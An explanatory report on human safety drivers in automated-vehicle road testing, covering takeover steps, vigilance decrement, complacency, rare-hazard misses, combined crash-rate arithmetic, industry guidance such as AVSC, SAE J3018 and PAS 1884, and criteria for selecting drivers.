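# Improving the reliability of safety drivers in automated-vehicle testing

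## What a safety driver does

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus that can do all of the driving itself, at least in some places and conditions. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the driving. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer built that system. Companies usually test such vehicles on public roads for months or longer before letting them travel with nobody at the wheel. During that testing, a trained person called a safety driver rides along, normally in the driver's seat, to watch the system and take over when it errs. Standards bodies also use the terms "in-vehicle fallback test driver" and "safety operator".

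Companies test on public roads because testing on tracks and in simulators is not enough. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Templeton compares this to teaching a teenager to drive, which starts in an empty car park that soon stops being useful. He adds that nobody would trust a vehicle for real service without a good record on real roads, and that only testing with safety drivers can build that record. He admits that this puts the public at risk, and proposes that the vehicle and safety driver together should be no more dangerous than an ordinary person in an ordinary car, the level of risk people already accept from pizza delivery.

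The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019), an industry group, gives the safety driver one responsibility, which is to keep the vehicle operating safely while the automated driving system is driving. It divides this into two duties, anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle if one happens. The safety driver uses the normal brake, accelerator, steering wheel and gear selector, and after taking over is an ordinary driver until the system is turned back on.

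*Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2018) describes safety drivers sitting with their hands loosely around the wheel and a foot just above the pedals. They typically worked in pairs, with a colleague in the passenger seat who watched the computing system on a laptop and took notes. Companies usually limited a turn at the wheel to about two hours. AVSC recommends that crews inspect the sensors and review the system's known limitations before a trip, and that they report problems and document every unplanned takeover afterwards.

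### How the job differs from other kinds of driving

An ordinary driver steers, controls speed and watches the road. Steering keeps the driver watching much of the time, because a driver who stops looking soon drifts out of the lane. When an automated driving system does the steering, the safety driver must still watch the road, but without that prompt to keep looking. The safety driver must also check whether the system is responding to what is on the road.

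A safety driver's job is closer to that of a driving instructor. Instructors also supervise an unreliable driver, often with their own brake pedal. Templeton thinks safety driving is somewhat harder, mainly because it goes on for so long and attention gets harder to sustain as the vehicle improves. The errors are also less familiar. Instructors were once learners and know roughly what learners get wrong, whereas an automated driving system can sense some things better than a person and still fail at perception or judgement that a person finds easy.

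An employer selects, trains and pays a safety driver to stay vigilant while supervising an unfinished automated driving system. People often confuse this job with the role of someone who owns a car with driver assistance, who must also stay vigilant but has not been selected, trained or paid to do so. SAE International, the engineering body that writes many vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into levels. At Levels 1 and 2, the owner still does part of the driving and must supervise the rest. Researchers at the University of York give Tesla's Autopilot as an example and ask whether an average driver can reasonably be expected to stay vigilant while the car does most of the driving.

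At Level 3 the car drives itself but sometimes needs a person to take over. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes this handover in two stages. The car issues a takeover request, and then the person takes the wheel and pedals and deals with the traffic. A person can also take over unprompted, as the University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* points out. This matters most for a safety driver, because a prototype won't request a takeover for a pedestrian it has failed to detect.

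### The steps of a takeover

A takeover lasts only a few seconds, but it helps to divide it into five steps because each can go wrong separately. In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) proposed a similar breakdown for ordinary motorists, a routine called CHAT ("CHeck, Assess and Takeover").

Fortune (2026) covered a demonstration ride in which a test car from the British company Wayve cruised through North London at 30 km/h. Suppose a test car is travelling at that speed along a narrow two-way street. A delivery van has stopped in its lane, and a cyclist is approaching in the other lane at 18 km/h. The car should wait behind the van, but its software has failed to detect the cyclist, and it starts to pull out when the cyclist is 40 metres away. At those speeds they would meet in about three seconds. Firm braking would prevent the collision if it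 began within about two seconds.

1. Notice the situation. The safety driver has to see both the cyclist and the car's first movement to the right or left. This step fails if he or she is looking at the dashboard display at that moment.
2. Predict that the vehicle will not handle it. This may be the hardest step, because a car that is about to give way and a car that is not can look identical until the point where braking should begin. If the car has yielded correctly at five parked vans that morning, the safety driver may well expect it to yield at the sixth.
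3. Decide what to do. Braking is right here. A safety driver who hesitates, or who chooses to steer back into the lane when the van is already too close, has seen the danger and still fails.
4. Act. The foot may have slid back to the floor, or may find the wrong pedal. The equipment matters too, since pressing the brake has to switch control to the person every time.
5. Regain stable control. The car is now stationary and partly in the wrong lane, perhaps with traffic behind it. The safety driver has to know that the automated driving system is off and move the car somewhere safe. AVSC wants training to cover how to recognise whether the system is engaged, precisely so that there is no confusion about who is driving.

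Many takeovers are far easier than this. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*, citing the magazine Autocar, mentions a robotaxi in Whitehall that stopped behind a car parked in the middle of the road, as if it had joined a queue. The safety driver drove around the parked car. Because the robotaxi was standing still, a slow response would only have delayed the passengers. A count of successful takeovers that includes many cases like this one is weak evidence of what would happen with the cyclist.

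### Skill, attention and time

Suppose the safety driver fails and the car hits the cyclist. There are three possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

One reason a safety driver may fail to stop the car is lack of attention. If the driver would have stopped had they been watching the road, more braking practice will not help much. Shorter shifts, a second crew member, or a system that monitors the driver might help. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) discusses monitoring systems that track the driver's state and issue alerts in real time.

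Safety drivers can also fail through lack of skill. A driver who is watching may still misjudge the car, or swerve when they should brake. A better-prepared driver would have responded correctly, so training and practice are the obvious remedies.

The third is lack of time. If the cyclist had come out from behind the van ten metres ahead, the safety driver would have had about three-quarters of a second before the collision, and even an alert and well-practised driver would probably have failed. The company can fix this only by changing the test itself, for instance by lowering the speed or choosing easier streets.

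Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, reach a similar division by asking what a company would have to show in a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. They give three conditions. The supervisor must be alert and able to respond in time, must manage failures adequately, and must face a pattern of failures that a person can supervise. These conditions match attention, skill and time only roughly, because the last one also covers how often failures occur, which affects attention.

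The causes also mix in a real crash. In the street example, a one-second glance away uses half of the two seconds available, so a lapse of attention can look afterwards like a shortage of time. Investigators need to know where the safety driver was looking, and when, to distinguish the two.

### What reliability means

A dangerous failure is an error of the automated driving system that would lead to a crash if nobody intervened. The miss probability is the chance that the safety driver fails to prevent the crash, given a dangerous failure:

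miss probability = dangerous failures that end in a crash ÷ all dangerous failures

A reliable safety driver has a low probability of missing a dangerous failure under stated conditions. Templeton suggests that this probability might be one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and that companies should measure it on the road or in simulators. If a vehicle had one dangerous failure every 10,000 miles, a safety driver who missed one in 100 would crash every million miles on average, and a driver who missed one in 1,000 would crash every ten million.

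Good performance at each step does not guarantee a low overall probability of a miss. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety driver gets each of the five steps right 99% of the time, given that the earlier steps went well. The chance of getting all five right is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, which leaves a nearly one in 20 chance of a miss.

The words "under stated conditions" are needed because a person's miss probability varies with the situation. A figure measured on a quiet track in the first half-hour of a shift, with a failure due at any moment, does not apply to the second hour of an uneventful night drive in the city. A useful claim must specify at least the kind of failure, the speed, the time available to respond and how long the person had been watching.

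A safety driver's reliability is different from general driving ability. A merely competent motorist who keeps watching and brakes early might make a better safety driver than a racing driver who can recover any skid but gets bored after twenty minutes. In an article on a new certification scheme for test drivers, the U.S. Army explained that the part for automated vehicles would examine drivers' cognitive processes as well as their basic driving, because knowing one's own mental state and staying focused are critical when the vehicle does most of the driving.

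A company wants a low miss probability and also wants to learn how the car drives on its own. A safety driver could get the miss probability close to zero by taking over at every parked van, but the engineers would never find out what the car would have done. Axios reported that Argo AI, which was developing automated driving for Ford, had a "no heroes" policy on retaking control. Its president, Peter Rander, wanted the car to gain experience, but he warned that bad things happen when safety drivers let the car get too close.

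### The guidance documents

Three documents describe how companies should select, train and oversee safety drivers. None of them is a law.

AVSC issued its best practice in November 2019. Car makers including Toyota, GM and Ford had formed the consortium with SAE International that April, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International's *OEMs collaborate to develop automated vehicle safety driver procedures* (2019), and AVSC announced in 2023 that Uber and Waymo had joined. The best practice covers testing of Level 4 and Level 5 systems, which are meant to drive without a person standing by, and AVSC presents it as a voluntary baseline. AVSC does not seem to have published a later edition. In August 2026, it issued a document on a different job, assisting driverless vehicles remotely (AVSC, 2026).

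SAE J3018 is the older and more formal of the two documents. AVSC took its definition of a fallback test driver from the September 2019 edition and meant its own text to complement J3018. The December 2020 revision, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), incorporated the AVSC material and raised the document's status from an information report to a recommended practice. It covers Levels 3 to 5 and excludes remote supervision and owners' driver assistance. It was still the latest edition in SAE International's catalogue in August 2026. Koopman (2024), in *SAE J3018 for operational safety*, thinks every company that tests on public roads should follow J3018, but he finds it "a bit light" on measuring whether the safety driver reduces risk. He reads it as assuming that training will be enough.

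The British counterpart is PAS 1884, *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling. Guide* (2021), published by BSI, the national standards body. It covers many of the same topics, including skills testing, refresher training and monitoring, and it also applies to operators who stand outside the vehicle and keep it in sight. BSI's catalogue lists no replacement, but BSI has updated a companion document, PAS 1881, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026). PAS 1881 sets requirements for the safety case behind a trial with a safety driver on board. The company must show, among other things, that the override controls are dependable enough to count as a safety measure, which is directly relevant to the fourth step of a takeover.

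SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*, issued in July 2026, describes how an examiner can certify an individual's skill as a safety driver. Drivers can take the certificate to another employer as evidence of their skill, but an examination provides only limited evidence of how attentive they will be in the fourth month of routine testing.

### Who uses safety drivers at the end of 2026

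Safety drivers remain common, although several companies now run vehicles in the United States with nobody on board to take over. In London, Uber and Wayve began carrying passengers in September 2026 with drivers still on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the London law firm Anthony Gold, argues that the safety driver's duty to monitor the car may take these rides outside Britain's strict-liability rules for self-driving vehicles. The people profiled in CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) do the same job in Singapore, where their tasks include learning to drive left-hand-drive vehicles and giving feedback on how the vehicle performs.

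Other companies have recently removed the safety driver. Lucid, Nuro and Uber started driverless tests in the Bay Area in November 2026, after testing more than 100 cars in San Francisco and Houston with a person in every driver's seat, according to Kothari (2026) in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*. The driverless tests required a separate California permit, issued in May according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (2026). Awan (2026), in *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in Austin*, reported that Tesla began offering these rides in January. Tesla's earlier monitors had an emergency kill switch, The Drive noted, which is much more limited than a full set of driving controls.

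A company that has removed safety drivers in one place may still use them in new cities or vehicles. Waymo had logged 170 million miles in the United States with no human driver when it started automated driving in London, where it put trained specialists behind the wheel. In the summer of 2026, while it was preparing to go driverless in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, it announced that its newest vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, would begin driving itself with a specialist present (Waymo, 2026).

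## Why supervision gets harder as the vehicle improves

Early in testing, an automated vehicle makes so many errors that the safety driver can rarely relax. A year later, the same vehicle may drive for weeks without needing help, but the driver must still be ready when it does. Dangerous failures have become rarer, but the driver is more likely to miss each one. If the driver's reliability falls fast enough, crashes can become more frequent even as the vehicle improves.

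Supervision gets harder partly because people tend to get worse at spotting hazards the longer they watch, check less often on a system that has worked well, and overlook rare events even when they are paying attention.

### Vigilance decrement

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested for this decline in a driving simulator. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), 22 young adults spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself. They watched vehicles that had stopped at intersections and pressed a button on the steering wheel when one had stopped in an unsafe position, a hazard the simulated car could not detect. By the end of the drive,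 they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning and reacted more slowly. They also found the work demanding and stressful, even though they weren't driving.

When detection falls by 30%, misses can rise by a far larger percentage. Suppose a safety driver detects 99 of every 100 hazards at the start of a shift. After a 30% fall, the driver would detect about 69, and misses would rise from 1 to about 31 in every 100.

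A later study, *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024), found that drivers' vigilance declined more steeply when the car did the driving than when they drove themselves. According to the consultancy Visual Expert, nearly all studies find that people supervising a car respond more slowly the longer the automation has been driving, though it adds that most of the studies used Level 2 systems.

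The size of the effect for a safety driver on a real street is less clear. The volunteers were not professionals, and pressing a button tests only whether they noticed the hazard, which is the first step of a takeover. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the tasks in driving experiments and the classic vigilance decrement often cited to explain them. They also found major differences in instructions and conditions between simulator and on-road experiments. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive four production vehicles on real roads for *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, and described the accuracy of detection tasks for measuring vigilance there as "yet unproven". The laboratory evidence for a decline is good, but the 30% figure should not be applied to a professional crew.

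### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system because it has worked well so far. Rest may restore a tired driver's vigilance, but complacency comes from experience with the system, so a safety driver can be complacent from the start of a shift. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring people's tendency towards complacency, cites research finding it in experts as well as novices. Highly reliable systems make it more likely, particularly when they give no explanation for their behaviour. The paper also describes an experiment that varied the automation's reliability. People detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people doing the task manually.

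Complacent drivers often start doing something else. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an analysis of 12 studies in which drivers of automated cars completed more than 2.5 times as many tasks on an in-vehicle display as manual drivers. It also cites an experiment by Merat and Jamson, in which drivers using automation responded to critical events much later than manual drivers, even with an audible takeover request. Merat and Jamson suggested that these drivers were less aware of their surroundings and may also have been waiting for the sound. Waiting for an alert would be dangerous for a safety driver, who often has to take over without one.

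The best-known evidence from real roads comes from Google, whose self-driving car project later became Waymo. In a trial in 2012 and 2013, Google let employees who had not worked on the technology use an early version of it on freeways, according to *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues. The car stayed in its lane and controlled its speed, and the employee had to monitor it continuously. Each employee first had two hours of training on what the system could and could not do. They knew the system was experimental and that Google was monitoring them.

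The cameras still recorded people using personal devices and taking their hands off the wheel for long periods. Some had microsleeps, and some slept at the wheel for extended periods. Incautious behaviour occurred in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes and in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes. These effects appeared within two weeks, and by the end every participant had been clearly inattentive at times.

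Part of the gap between 66% and 11% arises because longer sessions allow more time for a lapse. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes and lapses occurred at a constant rate, a session would have to last about an hour and a half to have a 66% chance of containing one. Unless the long sessions typically lasted that long, lapses must have occurred at a higher rate in them.

These were briefly trained employees, not professional safety drivers, and nobody had selected them for vigilance. The system was also closer to driver assistance than to the vehicles Waymo tests now. The trial is therefore good evidence of what happens when a company relies on instructions and a short course, but weaker evidence about a well-run professional crew. But professional training may not remove the problem. Favaro and colleagues cite aviation research that observed microsleeps and reduced brain activity even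 in highly trained airline pilots.

### The tendency to miss rare targets

Even a person who is awake and looking for hazards misses a larger share of them when they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have often observed it in people searching luggage for weapons and medical scans for tumours.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, used dashboard-camera videos to test whether drivers miss more hazards when hazards are rare. Licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 watched clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response to avoid a collision. In four of the five experiments, which had 16 participants each, half of the clips contained a hazard in one session and 4% did in the other. The drivers missed about twice as large a share of the hazards in the 4% session.

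People miss even the most dangerous hazards more often when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, tested this by combining the results with danger ratings of every clip from 48 other drivers. People missed dangerous hazards less often overall. But when they were told after each clip whether they had been right, they still missed the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%. The effect was much smaller without feedback.

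A fifth experiment used prevalences of 10% and 1%, which are closer to those in real driving. Half of its 32 participants learned about the low-prevalence effect beforehand, but this did not reduce the effect. A company therefore can't expect to fix the problem by warning its safety drivers about it.

Song and Wolfe think the main cause is how people decide what counts as a hazard, and that attention plays a smaller part. When hazards are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one. In the street example from the previous section, a safety driver might see the car edge towards the cyclist but wait for slightly more evidence of an error before braking.

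Judging short clips on a screen is different from supervising a car for an hour, so the doubling is only a rough guide. Even the 1% session contained far more hazards than a safety driver would meet. A safety driver who averages 20 miles per hour for five hours a day supervises 100 miles a day. At that rate, a vehicle with one dangerous failure every 1,000 miles would produce one every ten working days, and a vehicle with one every 10,000 miles would produce one every 100 working days, or about five months.

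Simulator studies often remove this wait. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated trial contained a silent failure that put the car on course for a side collision with a motorcycle. The researchers also warned participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions. The design is reasonable for studying how people intervene, but someone who experiences a failure in every trial has much more reason to expect one than a safety driver in the fifth month of testing.

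### What safety drivers say about the work

For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight companies in China. The drivers' answers don't fully match the laboratory results. Twenty-four said that supervising the vehicle took much more attention than driving it themselves. Few said their attention fell, even over long periods, and some said it rose because they became more tense.

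Several things might have kept these drivers attentive. They usually worked for no more than an hour at a time, on busy urban roads and in vehicles that still made mistakes, and their own safety was at stake. One said he prayed every morning to come home safely. He also described nearly hitting an obstacle while testing a car that an engineer had told him was fixed. Several drivers had to relearn what the car could do after each software update, because the engineers told them only roughly what had changed.

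The drivers also had reasons to give a favourable account. Eight said their companies would punish or even dismiss them for an accident, and Chu and colleagues accept that some may have been reluctant to admit lapses. People may also misjudge their own alertness, as Favaro and colleagues note that vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy.

The interviews still contain signs of monotony and fatigue. One safety driver said that staring at the car every day had left her feeling "extinguished", and another was very tired by the end of each day. At the first driver's previous company, the car often braked abruptly and she finished the day in a bad mood. Her current company's car was smoother, and she felt much better. A smoother ride is more pleasant for safety drivers, but it also gives them fewer reminders that the car can fail.

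### Combining the vehicle's failures with the driver's misses

Koopman and Osyk treat the test vehicle and the person supervising it as one system. What matters to other road users is how often that combined system crashes:

crash rate = (dangerous-failure rate × miss probability) + rate of crashes caused by mistaken takeovers

The product covers missed dangerous failures. The added term covers crashes caused by the safety driver's intervention, such as when a van rear-ends the car after the driver brakes hard for no good reason.

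A vehicle early in testing might have one dangerous failure every 1,000 miles, and its safety driver might miss one in 100 of them. Not counting crashes caused by mistaken takeovers, the vehicle would crash once every 100,000 miles on average. After a year of development, it might have only one dangerous failure every 10,000 miles. But if the safety driver has relaxed and now misses one in five, the vehicle would crash once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

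The vehicle now travels ten times as far between dangerous failures, but it crashes twice as often because the miss probability rose twentyfold, from 1% to 20%. If the miss probability had risen only to 10%, the crash rate would have stayed the same. Testing gets more dangerous whenever the miss probability grows by a larger factor than the distance between dangerous failures.

The low-prevalence effect alone would not raise a safety driver's miss probability twentyfold. In the video experiments, hazards became about 12 times rarer and misses roughly doubled, and with numbers like those the combined system would still get much safer. A large vigilance decrement could produce a twentyfold rise, as the fall from 99 to 69 detections in 100 shows. Complacency could too, since a person who is asleep or reading a phone may miss nearly every failure that needs a quick response. The safety driver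 would have to be unavailable for about a fifth of the dangerous failures to miss one in five for this reason alone. That seems plausible for the employees in Google's trial but rather high for a professional who changes over every hour. None of the experiments above measured how a professional crew's miss probability changes as its vehicle improves, so the size of the rise remains a guess.

### The valley of degraded supervision

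Koopman and Osyk describe five regions of development, according to how often the vehicle fails.

| Failures | What happens to supervision |
|---|---|
| Frequent and dangerous | The vehicle tries to leave the road every few seconds. The supervisor should end the test, and the company should not be using public roads. |
| Moderately frequent | The supervisor tends to stay attentive because another failure is likely within seconds or minutes. The main risks are a poor response and eventual fatigue. |
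| Infrequent | The supervisor may lose focus and respond late or wrongly. Failures are still common enough to make this dangerous. |
| Very infrequent | The vehicle is almost safe enough alone. If it also detects most of its own failures and gives early warning, even a rather disengaged supervisor may cope. |
| Essentially never | The supervisor is there in case the belief that the vehicle never fails is wrong. It is hard to know how well he or she would perform. |

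The stretch with infrequent vehicle failures has been called the "valley of degraded supervision". The supervisor's chance of failing probably keeps rising after the valley, but this matters less because the vehicle by then makes so few errors.

Koopman and Osyk illustrate this argument with two hypothetical curves, one for a vehicle that people can supervise well and one for a vehicle that they supervise badly. On the second, lower curve, the vehicle and supervisor together are for a time less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. Because the curves are not based on measurements of safety drivers, a company cannot use them to work out at what mileage this period would begin for its own vehicle or how far safety would drop.

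Some evidence supports the general shape of the valley. An experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable is consistent with it. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, an interview study of Tesla owners, found complacency with Autopilot but not with FSD Beta, then a test version of more ambitious software. Autopilot users described working on laptops, and one mentioned driving 44 miles without looking up. The Chinese safety drivers said they stayed alert, but their vehicles often needed help. They would fit the region of moderately frequent failures, so their account is only weak evidence against the valley.

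All of this evidence is indirect, and some of it conflicts. The Tesla study cites on-road research by Stapel and colleagues that found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partially automated driving. The interviews with owners also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

If the valley exists, a company should not lengthen shifts or put one person in the car instead of two when its vehicle goes from failing every day to failing every few months, though it will be tempted to. Koopman and Osyk argue that supervision should become stricter at this point. They also want the company to revisit its safety case as the failure rate falls, because evidence that people could supervise an earlier version of the vehicle does not show that they can supervise the current one.

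### How reliable the safety driver would have to be

The same model gives the miss probability that would make a test vehicle as safe as an ordinary car. Ignoring mistaken takeovers again:

required miss probability = miles between dangerous failures ÷ miles between human drivers' crashes

A human benchmark is hard to choose. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* gives one accident reported to police every 500,000 miles, a figure from 2018 for which Templeton names no source. It is adequate as a rough figure, but a company making a serious claim would need a current one for the roads where it tests. Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, warns that any comparison with human drivers has to specify which driver, when and where.

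To match the benchmark, a safety driver could miss no more than one in 500 dangerous failures if the vehicle had one every 1,000 miles, one in 50 if it had one every 10,000 miles, and one in five if it had one every 100,000 miles. In the worked example, the driver who missed one in 100 was already five times too unreliable at one failure every 1,000 miles, and the driver who missed one in five was ten times too unreliable at one every 10,000 miles. Without becoming more attentive, the second driver would match the benchmark if the vehicle improved by another factor of ten, but the company has to reach that point without a serious crash.

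At the other extreme, Templeton mentions a report that Uber's cars once needed help every 13 miles. If each case had been a dangerous failure, the safety driver could have missed only about one in 38,000. Templeton argues that no system is too poor to test with a safety driver, and he points to cruise control, which people have to correct every few miles and rarely forget to. Koopman and Osyk disagree, at least for a vehicle that repeatedly starts to drive off the road. Cruise control seems a weak comparison because it always leaves the steering to the driver, who knows exactly what it won't do. A prototype that fails every few miles in unfamiliar ways would be much harder to supervise. Templeton does accept that a better system can be harder to supervise, and he suggests that there may be a "valley of danger" in which a system is good enough to make even professionals complacent.

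Mistaken takeovers can also cause crashes, which leaves less room for missed failures. A target of one crash every 500,000 miles allows two crashes per million miles. If mistaken takeovers cause half a crash per million miles, missed failures can cause only one and a half. At one dangerous failure every 10,000 miles, the safety driver could then miss only about one failure in 67, instead of one in 50.

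This part of the crash rate will not shrink just because the vehicle improves. Twenty-one of the 26 people Chu and colleagues interviewed said they preferred to take control in risky situations even if the vehicle's decision might be correct. That preference is sensible when the vehicle drives badly. As the vehicle improves, more of these takeovers will interrupt a correct decision, and sudden braking or swerving carries some risk of its own.

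A company could also match the human crash rate and still kill people more often than ordinary drivers do. Koopman's slides give a 2019 rate of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States, or about one death every 90 million miles. Human drivers have a police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so there is about one death for every 180 of those crashes. If a prototype's typical error is failing to see pedestrians, a larger share of its crashes will be fatal.

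### Whether the vehicle and the driver fail independently

Templeton proposes that the errors of the car and those of the safety driver "should be reasonably independent events". If so, a company could measure how often each fails and multiply the two rates to estimate how often both fail together. But he notes that safety drivers may be more diligent in complex situations, where the car is also more likely to err, which would make joint failures rarer than this estimate. He also expects drivers to become more complacent as the car improves.

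Because drivers grow more complacent as the car improves, the assumption of independence fails over a whole testing programme. A driver's probability of missing a failure depends on how often the car fails, so a company can't measure that probability in the first month and apply it in the twelfth. Independence might still hold for one version of the software over a few weeks, depending on whether the situations that make the car more likely to fail also make the driver more likely to miss the failure.

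Suppose a vehicle has one dangerous failure every 10,000 miles, and its safety driver would miss 2% of failures if they were spread evenly over all the miles driven. Multiplying these rates gives one crash every 500,000 miles. Now suppose that a tenth of the miles are driven in darkness or low sun, and that the safety driver would miss 11% of failures there and 1% elsewhere, which still averages 2% over all the miles. If half of the vehicle's failures happen in darkness or low sun, the safety driver will miss 6% of them, and the vehicle will crash every 167,000 miles, three times as often as the first calculation predicted.

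In Templeton's more optimistic case, the safety driver concentrates so well on the hard miles that he or she misses only 0.2% of failures there, and 2.2% elsewhere. The average is again 2%, but because half of the failures happen on the hard miles, the vehicle crashes only once every 833,000 miles.

Both cases probably occur. A crowded junction may confuse the software and also make the safety driver more alert. Darkness can hide a pedestrian from both a camera and a person, and concentrating harder will only partly help. The interviews by Chu and colleagues support the idea that unpredictable traffic keeps safety drivers alert, but they don't show that alertness makes up for poor visibility.

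Safety drivers' expectations also make supervision harder as the car improves. Drivers learn where their car usually goes wrong and watch it more closely there, so they should catch many of its familiar failures. The remaining failures are more likely to happen where the car has always done well, which is where the driver is least prepared to intervene. One driver in the interviews said his company had told him that the radar often missed low objects, but that he found it hard to act on this when an obstacle suddenly appeared. He remembered the lesson after an obstacle startled him.

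The same problem arises if a company multiplies the error rates of two crew members. They are looking through the same windscreen at the same dark street, and each may assume that the other is watching, so their errors may not be independent. If they were independent, and each person missed one failure in 50, both would miss only one in 2,500. Templeton's more modest claim that a pair should do better than one person is easier to defend.

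A company can avoid assuming that driver misses are independent of vehicle failures by measuring how often safety drivers miss dangerous failures, under the conditions in which those failures occur. A crew's average attentiveness over all its miles is not a substitute for this miss rate. Software updates are a particular concern because they can introduce new failures while the safety driver's expectations are still based on the old version.

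## Selecting people for the job

If safety drivers become more likely to miss a failure as the vehicle improves, a company will want to hire the people whose performance falls least. Recruiters can assess three things: driving skill (handling the vehicle and reading traffic), sustained attention (the ability to keep watching when very little happens), and attitude to the technology (how far a person trusts an automated system and how readily they suspect it of making a mistake).

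These qualities don't necessarily go together. A bus driver with a clean twenty-year record might stop watching after half an hour with nothing to do. Someone who never looks away from the road might trust the software so much that they brake too late. Driving skill is the easiest of the three to test, so a company can select mainly for skill without meaning to.

### What the industry criteria screen for

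AVSC recommends six checks on applicants. Most relate to lack of skill or lack of attention, although AVSC does not sort them by cause of failure.

| Check | Recommendation | Cause of failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Driving experience | At least three years as a licensed driver, with a valid licence for the class of vehicle | Lack of skill |
| Driving record | No serious moving violations, such as drink-driving, street racing or excessive speeding, in the three years before applying | Bad judgement behind the wheel, which is partly a lack of skill |
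| Driving evaluation | A pass in a basic skills assessment early in recruitment | Lack of skill |
| Mindset | Interviews and questionnaires about motivation, demeanour, communication and interest in technology | Lack of attention, especially through complacency |
| Drug screening | A test by a third party for at least opiates, cocaine, marijuana, PCP and amphetamines | Lack of attention and impaired responses |
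| Background check | A search of at least three years for safety-related violations, offences and felonies, with any felony disqualifying the applicant | General irresponsibility, and so attention only indirectly |

None of these checks deals with lack of time, which a company can fix only by changing the test.

Five of the six checks set a minimum standard. They usefully keep out people who would be obviously dangerous, but a great many ordinary motorists would pass them all. Even requiring a clean crash record would exclude few people. At the rate used earlier of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have one every 50 years on average, so three years without a crash is weak evidence of unusual skill. *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses* (Calvert, Parkin and colleagues, 2019), an evidence review for a British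 bus trial, notes that the government's code of practice calls for several years' experience with the class of vehicle, which is stricter but still a minimum.

Unlike the other checks, the mindset check tests for a quality that a good supervisor needs. AVSC wants people who are interested in new technology but not naively confident in it, and who expect the vehicle to fail.

But AVSC does not specify a questionnaire or a pass mark, and most applicants could guess that they should claim to distrust the software. Even sincere distrust may not stop drivers from missing hazards. In the dashboard-camera experiments described earlier, people who had learned about the low-prevalence effect still missed rare hazards just as often.

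Outsiders can find it hard to learn how a company applies criteria like these. TRL's *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019) is the public version of a safety case for a trial in Greenwich. It mentions internal documentation on how the developer selected its safety drivers but does not give the criteria.

### Whether tests can predict sustained attention

People differ widely in how well they keep watching, so a test that identified the best would be valuable. In *Vigilant Warrior*, Weldon and Shingledecker (2009) report that earlier attempts to build one largely failed, and they suspect this was because most relied on a single personality trait. They combined several kinds of measure into a test battery for selecting military personnel.

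In the first study, 210 students watched pairs of letters flash on a screen for 12 minutes. Half had to report any matching pair, and the other half one particular pair. Detections fell over the 12 minutes, much as they do in longer tasks. The students also took personality and intelligence tests and answered questions about how they felt before and after the task.

The results were correlations, which range from 0, where a score is no guide to performance, to 1 or −1, where it is a perfect guide. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in people's performance that the score accounts for.

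Personality was only weakly related to performance on the task. Of the four personality factors, impulsivity had the strongest correlations, at −0.17 and −0.13 in the two versions of the task, and neither was statistically significant. Scores on a short reasoning test correlated more strongly, at 0.27 and 0.26, but still explained only about 7% of the differences in performance. Among the questionnaires, the strongest correlations were with how engaged people said they had felt during the task, at 0.46 and 0.40. When they answered the same kind of question beforehand, the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.12.

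Letting applicants try a monotonous task and then asking them about it may be more useful than asking in an interview whether they get bored. Some caution is needed, because people who knew they had done well may have remembered feeling more engaged.

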